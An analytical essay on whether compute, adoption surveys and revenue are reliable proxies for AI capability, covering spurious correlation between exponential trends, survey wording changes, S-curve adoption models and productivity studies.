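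Under all of these estimates, transistors account for a smaller share of the growth. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year, the combined effect equals a 15- to 30-fold annual increase in compute. Doubling chip performance every two years then contributes only 10% to 13% of that growth, measured in logarithms.

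### Capability sped up while compute did not

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. If capability followed training compute alone, steady growth in compute should have produced a steady rise in the ECI rather than this acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data available at successively later cut-off dates, then scoring them mainly on their error over the following six months. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating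 curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration more firmly than any particular rate.

The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models.

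The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon may be a shared measurement artefact. Benchmark designers respond to current models, so two measures that draw on similar tasks can speed up together. This is a good reason not to count them as independent evidence, but it does not explain why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on so many tests with less training compute.

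### Research and inference compute

Defenders of the link between compute and capability can reply that the final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Whitfill and colleagues base their analysis on R&D compute, so GPT-5 does not refute their findings.

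But growth in compute does not explain the acceleration in time horizons. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Its R&D compute therefore grew at most about 3.4-fold, assuming all the money went to new chips. In the model, that would make the time horizon about three times as long in a year. METR's January 2026 figure for models released since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, implies about 17 times as long. The spending figures are uncertain and new compute may take more than a year to have an effect, but the difference is large.

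Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, may account for part of the gains in AI capability. Reasoning models use more of it per answer because they write out their steps. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began to use more inference compute, rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and train models to write out their reasoning. It is therefore not possible to tell from the timing how much each change contributed.

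Counting research and inference compute makes the causal argument more plausible but harder to apply. Only the companies know how much compute they use for each. A forecaster can also make almost any result fit by adding another kind of compute whenever capability grows faster than the kinds already counted, so forecasters should choose the measure in advance.

### Why two rising series always seem related

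Compute and the time horizon have both grown exponentially, and a chart of one against the other shows a close fit. That would be true even if neither had any effect on the other. Suppose that

x = e^(at) and y = e^(bt)

If two series grow exponentially over time, with x = e^(at) and y = e^(bt), then ln y = (b/a) · ln x. Plotting ln y against ln x therefore gives a perfect straight line, even if the series are otherwise unrelated.

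For example, a transistor count that doubles every 24 months and a time horizon that doubles every seven months satisfy

horizon ∝ (transistors)^3.4

because 24/7 is about 3.4. A forecaster could report that every doubling of the transistor count brings 3.4 doublings of the time horizon, with an R² near 1. But if chipmakers doubled the transistor count overnight, nothing in this relation would show what happens to AI.

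Random errors hardly weaken the correlation between two fast-growing series. For example, one series might grow fivefold a year and another double every seven months, with an independent error of typically a factor of 1.65 in each yearly value. Over ten yearly values, the logarithms of the two series would still have an R² of about 0.97, because both series grow by much more than the size of the errors.

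A better test removes the shared trend. One way is to check whether capability rises unusually fast in years when compute does. In the example with random errors, the yearly changes in the two would be unrelated. Another way is to vary compute while keeping the date and the algorithms fixed, as the Llama and Qwen comparison does. That comparison is good evidence that compute raises the time horizon, but the correlation over time adds little to it.

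The record of changes in growth rates is still short and does not suggest a simple relation between computing power and AI capability. Growth in the computing power of new AI chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the ECI began to rise faster. This is weak evidence against a causal link, because leading developers may have taken a larger share of the chips and new chips take time to affect released models. A clearer test would come if training runs reach their economic limit around 2027 and developers don't compensate with more chips. If growth in training compute then slowed, growth in the time horizon would slow proportionally under Whitfill and colleagues' model only if growth in experimental compute slowed as well.

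## AI adoption and revenue as signs of capability

Adoption and revenue result from the use of AI systems, unlike computing power, which is an input. Forecasters who use them as a proxy for capability assume that better systems attract more users and revenue. These figures are plentiful and recent, but they also depend on prices, the devices people already own and how surveys word their questions.

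### Counting users, firms and dollars

OpenAI reports how many people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. The number had passed 300 million worldwide by December 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it at 800 million in October 2025. Like a count of internet users, this figure doesn't measure how much each person uses the service, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

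US surveys give very different levels of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 78% of workers were employed by a firm that used it, and 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) for their jobs.

The differences come mainly from whom each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If only these firms used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% of firms, but 56% of workers would be at a firm that used it.

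Revenue figures for AI companies are usually annualized, meaning that recent revenue is scaled up to a full year. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) takes its figures from OpenAI's chief financial officer. The latest figures have weaker support. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single unnamed source.

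| Company | Annualized revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6 billion | 2024 | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | over $20 billion | 2025 | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | near $70 billion | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | over $65 billion | end of July 2026 | One unnamed source |

In mid-August, The Business Times had reported that OpenAI's revenue was just over $40 billion a year. A rise of up to 75% in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the figures in the two reports may measure different things.

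### The Census Bureau's new question

The figure of 18% of firms comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and whose results the Census Bureau publishes every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions".

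The old wording could miss a lot of AI use. Kobie points out in *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* that firms may not see some tasks as part of directly producing a good or service. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no.

Allen's figures imply that adoption under the old question rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. By December, it was 18% under the new question. A chart that joins the two series shows adoption almost doubling in three months. At the old pace, it would have reached only about 11%, so the change in wording probably accounts for most of the jump.

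No single correction can make the series consistent, because the size of the jump varied by industry. Reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Growth can still be measured separately for the old and new questions. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months on the new question. This is equivalent to annual growth of about 35%, roughly half the 68% that Allen found for the last year of the old question.

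### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 modelled on the government's monthly labour survey. They adapted questions the government had asked since 1984 about computer use at work and at home, and put them to more than 10,000 people in August and November 2024.

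In the survey's first results, 40% of respondents used generative AI at work or elsewhere. A different online panel gave 41%. A Pew survey that sampled from postal addresses found 27% had used ChatGPT in early 2024, compared with 29% in the later online survey, so the online format probably did not inflate the results much.

The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the late-2024 figure to 45%. The newest value is 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026, from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

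| Technology | Starting date | Early adoption | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | August 1981 (IBM PC) | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | April 1995 (opened to commercial traffic) | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 45% after 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years |

By this measure, generative AI reached 60% in about half the time the internet took. Each starting date is meant to mark the first mass-market product. Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers, and they acknowledge that other dates are possible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Measured from that year, PCs took seven years to reach 20%, instead of three.

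An earlier start date for generative AI would narrow its lead. OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. Counting from then, generative AI took about four years to reach 45% adoption, while the internet took about five to reach nearly 40%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). ChatGPT is a reasonable choice for the first mass-market product, but counting from the product that became popular leaves out the slow years before it.

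When comparing ChatGPT's adoption with that of the PC and the internet, existing devices matter more than the starting date. A PC was expensive in 1984, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT is free to try on a phone or computer that people already own, and by 2022 about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access. The comparison is therefore between the spread of a service and the spread of the equipment that such services run on.

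Bick and colleagues' separate figures for work and private life support this explanation. Outside work, 34% of people used generative AI after two years, compared with 5% who used a PC at home after three. At work, where employers usually paid for the computers, the figures were 27% and 25%, so almost all of generative AI's lead came from use outside work. The journal version finds faster adoption at work too, but that conclusion changed after a revision of only a few percentage points.

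The adoption series also fails to follow capability over time. Adoption rose to about 45% in the 21 months between ChatGPT's release and August 2024, but by only 17 points in the next 21 months. Progress on the ECI sped up after September 2024, so a forecaster who used the share of users as a proxy would have wrongly inferred that capability progress was slowing.

Such a slowdown is normal on an S-curve. Further progress may appear in how much people use AI, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports rising use and larger time savings. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users use generative AI every day. It also cites one survey that shows use at work declining and two that show it growing toward 50%.

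### How price and substitution produce an S-curve

*Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) derives an S-curve of adoption from falling prices and buyers' willingness to switch. The derivation does not require the Bass model's assumption that users persuade other people to join.

In their model, buyers choose between an old good with a fixed price of 1 and a new good with price p. The quantities they buy are in the ratio

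new / old = [α / ((1 − α) · p)]^σ

Here α measures how much buyers like the new good apart from its price. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they switch when relative prices change. Halving p quadruples the ratio when σ = 2 but multiplies it by only 1.4 when σ = 0.5.

Narayanan and Pace then let the price fall exponentially, as in Moore's law, so that p = B · e^(−mt). The ratio of new to old grows exponentially, and the new good's share of the market becomes

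S(t) = 1 / (1 + K^σ · e^(−σmt))

where K = B · (1 − α)/α is the new good's initial disadvantage. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Its midpoint comes at ln K / m, and its steepness depends on the product σm.

For AI, p is a quality-adjusted price, so it falls when a developer charges less for the same system or offers a better system for the same money. Narayanan and Pace assume that it falls as a power of the computing power C used for the system:

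p ∝ C^(−δγ)

The exponent δ measures how fast a model's prediction errors shrink as compute grows, and γ measures how much a reduction in those errors is worth in a particular task. The paper estimates δ at about 0.05 and δγ at about 0.10 from a chart of results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. It describes the second value as a 10% price fall for every tenfold increase in compute, but its formula gives 21%, because 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. The estimate is also rough, since it treats points gained on a single benchmark as a fall in price.

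### Why the slope does not reveal capability

The product σm can be estimated from an adoption curve, but σ and m cannot be estimated separately. In the model, a technology that improves quickly but is hard to substitute can therefore have the same curve as one that improves slowly but is easy to substitute.

Narayanan and Pace's own scenarios show this. They calculate how long AI takes to win half of a market, using a variant of the model in which σ can rise with compute and the price falls at a rate τ. For a market where K is 500, three of their cases give the same answer:

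| Elasticity σ | Price decline τ | Yearly fall in price | Years to half the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39% | 6.2 |

Across all 27 scenarios, the time ranges from 1.55 to 43.28 years, with a median of 8.52. Narayanan and Pace do not advocate any particular scenario and invite readers to apply their own assumptions. They suggest that different tasks may follow different scenarios.

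The same progress in AI can also produce very different adoption curves. If compute grows fivefold a year and δγ is 0.10, the quality-adjusted price falls by about 15% a year. AI's share then takes about 27 years to climb from 10% to 90% if σ = 1, but only about seven if σ = 4. σ depends partly on contracts, regulation and the cost of retraining staff, which are not properties of the AI system.

Even a forecaster who knew σ could recover only the quality-adjusted price, which combines capability with the developer's pricing. Separating the two would require the price of the same system over time, and by then it would be simpler to test the system's capability directly. Narayanan and Pace propose a better use of the model, which is to compare the price curve with the adoption curve and, where they diverge, look for obstacles such as regulation.

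### Capability, applications and diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates three processes. Researchers improve what AI methods can do, companies build applications that make those capabilities useful, and people and organisations gradually adopt the applications and change how they work. They expect the last process, diffusion, to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, however fast the methods improve.

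OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that had finished training in early 2022, months before the release. Further training had made the model better at conversation, but a free chat window did much to turn a tool for developers into a product with hundreds of millions of users, so most of the jump in adoption came from the application rather than from a more capable model.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the comparison with PCs for this reason, and because it does not account for how much people use each technology. They cite an early estimate by Bick and colleagues that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. They also note that PCs were expensive, and argue that by some measures generative AI may have spread more slowly than PCs did.

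Later evidence supports the point about intensity. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (September 2026) reported that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI. The share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of job tasks.

AI can therefore spread slowly while its capabilities improve quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens forecasts of rapid economic change, which require all three processes to move quickly, but it is no reason to expect the best systems to stop improving.

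### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses revenue as an anchor for its forecasts, reasoning that customers pay for what AI systems can do. It treats a gain of about 15 ECI points as equivalent to a tenfold rise in revenue.

Revenue does have advantages over a count of users. It has no ceiling at 100%, it gives little weight to people who try a free product once, and paying customers can test a system on their own work. Errors in the revenue figures also matter less than they seem to. On the AI Futures scale, a change in revenue from R₁ to R₂ corresponds to

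ECI gain = 15 · log₁₀(R₂ / R₁)

The difference between the two recent reports for OpenAI, $40 billion and $70 billion, then corresponds to only 3.6 ECI points, or about three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Individual companies' revenue does not follow the anchor closely. At 14 ECI points a year, revenue should grow about 8.6-fold annually. OpenAI's revenue grew a little over threefold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it grew about 3.5-fold if the Axios figure is right, compared with the fivefold growth the anchor implies. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the anchor implies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026). That is about a threefold rise in one quarter, while the anchor implies 1.7-fold.

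Competition is a likely reason for the difference. Customers can move to another company for a small advantage in quality, price or convenience, so one developer's revenue can multiply without a matching gain in capability. An industry total would remove the effect of this switching. But competition also pushes prices down for everyone, so the value of better systems goes to customers instead of appearing in developers' revenue.

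A price cut can raise or lower revenue, depending on how much more customers buy. Suppose developers halve the price of a system without changing its capability. If demand rises by 41%, revenue falls by 29%, which the anchor would convert into a loss of 2.3 ECI points. If demand doubles, revenue stays the same. If demand quadruples, revenue doubles and the anchor implies a gain of 4.5 points.

Limits on computing capacity can also cause revenue to diverge from capability. Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, far less than the growth it saw in early 2026. A developer short of capacity may have to turn customers away or ration their use, and its revenue then depends on how many chips it has. Revenue can jump when a new data centre opens, even though the model hasn't changed.

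The relation will also have to change as revenue grows. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in roughly $135 billion a year, if the latest reports are right. Three more tenfold increases, equivalent to 45 ECI points or a little over three years at the recent rate, would bring that to $135 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. AI might enlarge the economy enough to allow some of this growth, but revenue growth would more probably slow well before then, and the slowdown would be weak evidence about capability.

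Revenue is most useful as a check on claims about economic value over a few years. If capability scores kept rising while revenue stalled across the industry, with stable prices and plenty of chips, forecasters would have reason to doubt that the scores measured anything customers need. Revenue is less useful for forecasting an exact ECI score, because revenue and ECI have both been rising and would correlate even if they were unrelated.

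### More code, few more releases

Customers may also pay for a system before they know what it is worth to them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared several stages of software production. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly.

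At the upper estimate, developers produced 2.8 times as much coding activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra work may have improved the software without adding releases. But faster coding does not remove the need for people to decide what to build, check the code and find users. A forecaster who used coding activity as a proxy would overestimate the gain in finished software, while one who used downloads might miss a real gain in coding ability.

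Surveys of companies show a similar gap. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In McKinsey's next survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

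Studies of single tasks find larger effects than surveys of total working time. Baily and colleagues list experiments in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI and programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. In Bick and colleagues' survey, people who used generative AI at work estimated that it saved them 5.4% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. Both results can be correct, because a large gain on one task may save only a small part of a working week. The savings workers report may also never appear in a company's accounts.

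### Adoption behind capability, and ahead of reliability

Adoption lags capability when an organisation has to rebuild its work around a technology. Baily and colleagues use the example of the electric dynamo. Factories gained something by replacing belts and steam power with electric motors, but gained more once they changed their layout, which took longer. Government agencies can be slower still. Narayanan and Pace note that the US tax agency did not expect to process all its paper documents digitally until the 2026 filing season, although effective image recognition had existed for years.

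People sometimes adopt AI before it performs reliably, most easily when it is free to try and they can spot its mistakes. According to the St. Louis Fed, the most common use of generative AI at work in August 2024 was writing messages and other communications, which 57% of recent users had done with it. A clumsy draft takes only a minute to correct, so AI can be widely used for such tasks even if it fails at many longer ones.

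Errors are more serious when users cannot easily check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted it widely before an outside evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases, so its wide adoption was a poor guide to how well it worked.

Managers may also adopt AI, or report adopting it, because others expect them to. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to present AI as a way to become more efficient, which could raise the figures in surveys of executives.

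Companies can cut back on a technology that disappoints them even while it improves. Wilkins reports in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies* that AI use at firms with more than 250 employees fell from nearly 14% in June 2025 to under 12% in August, as measured by the Census Bureau's old, narrowly worded question. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The fall may have been due to survey noise, failed projects or the question's wording, but it was not a sign that the best systems had become less capable.
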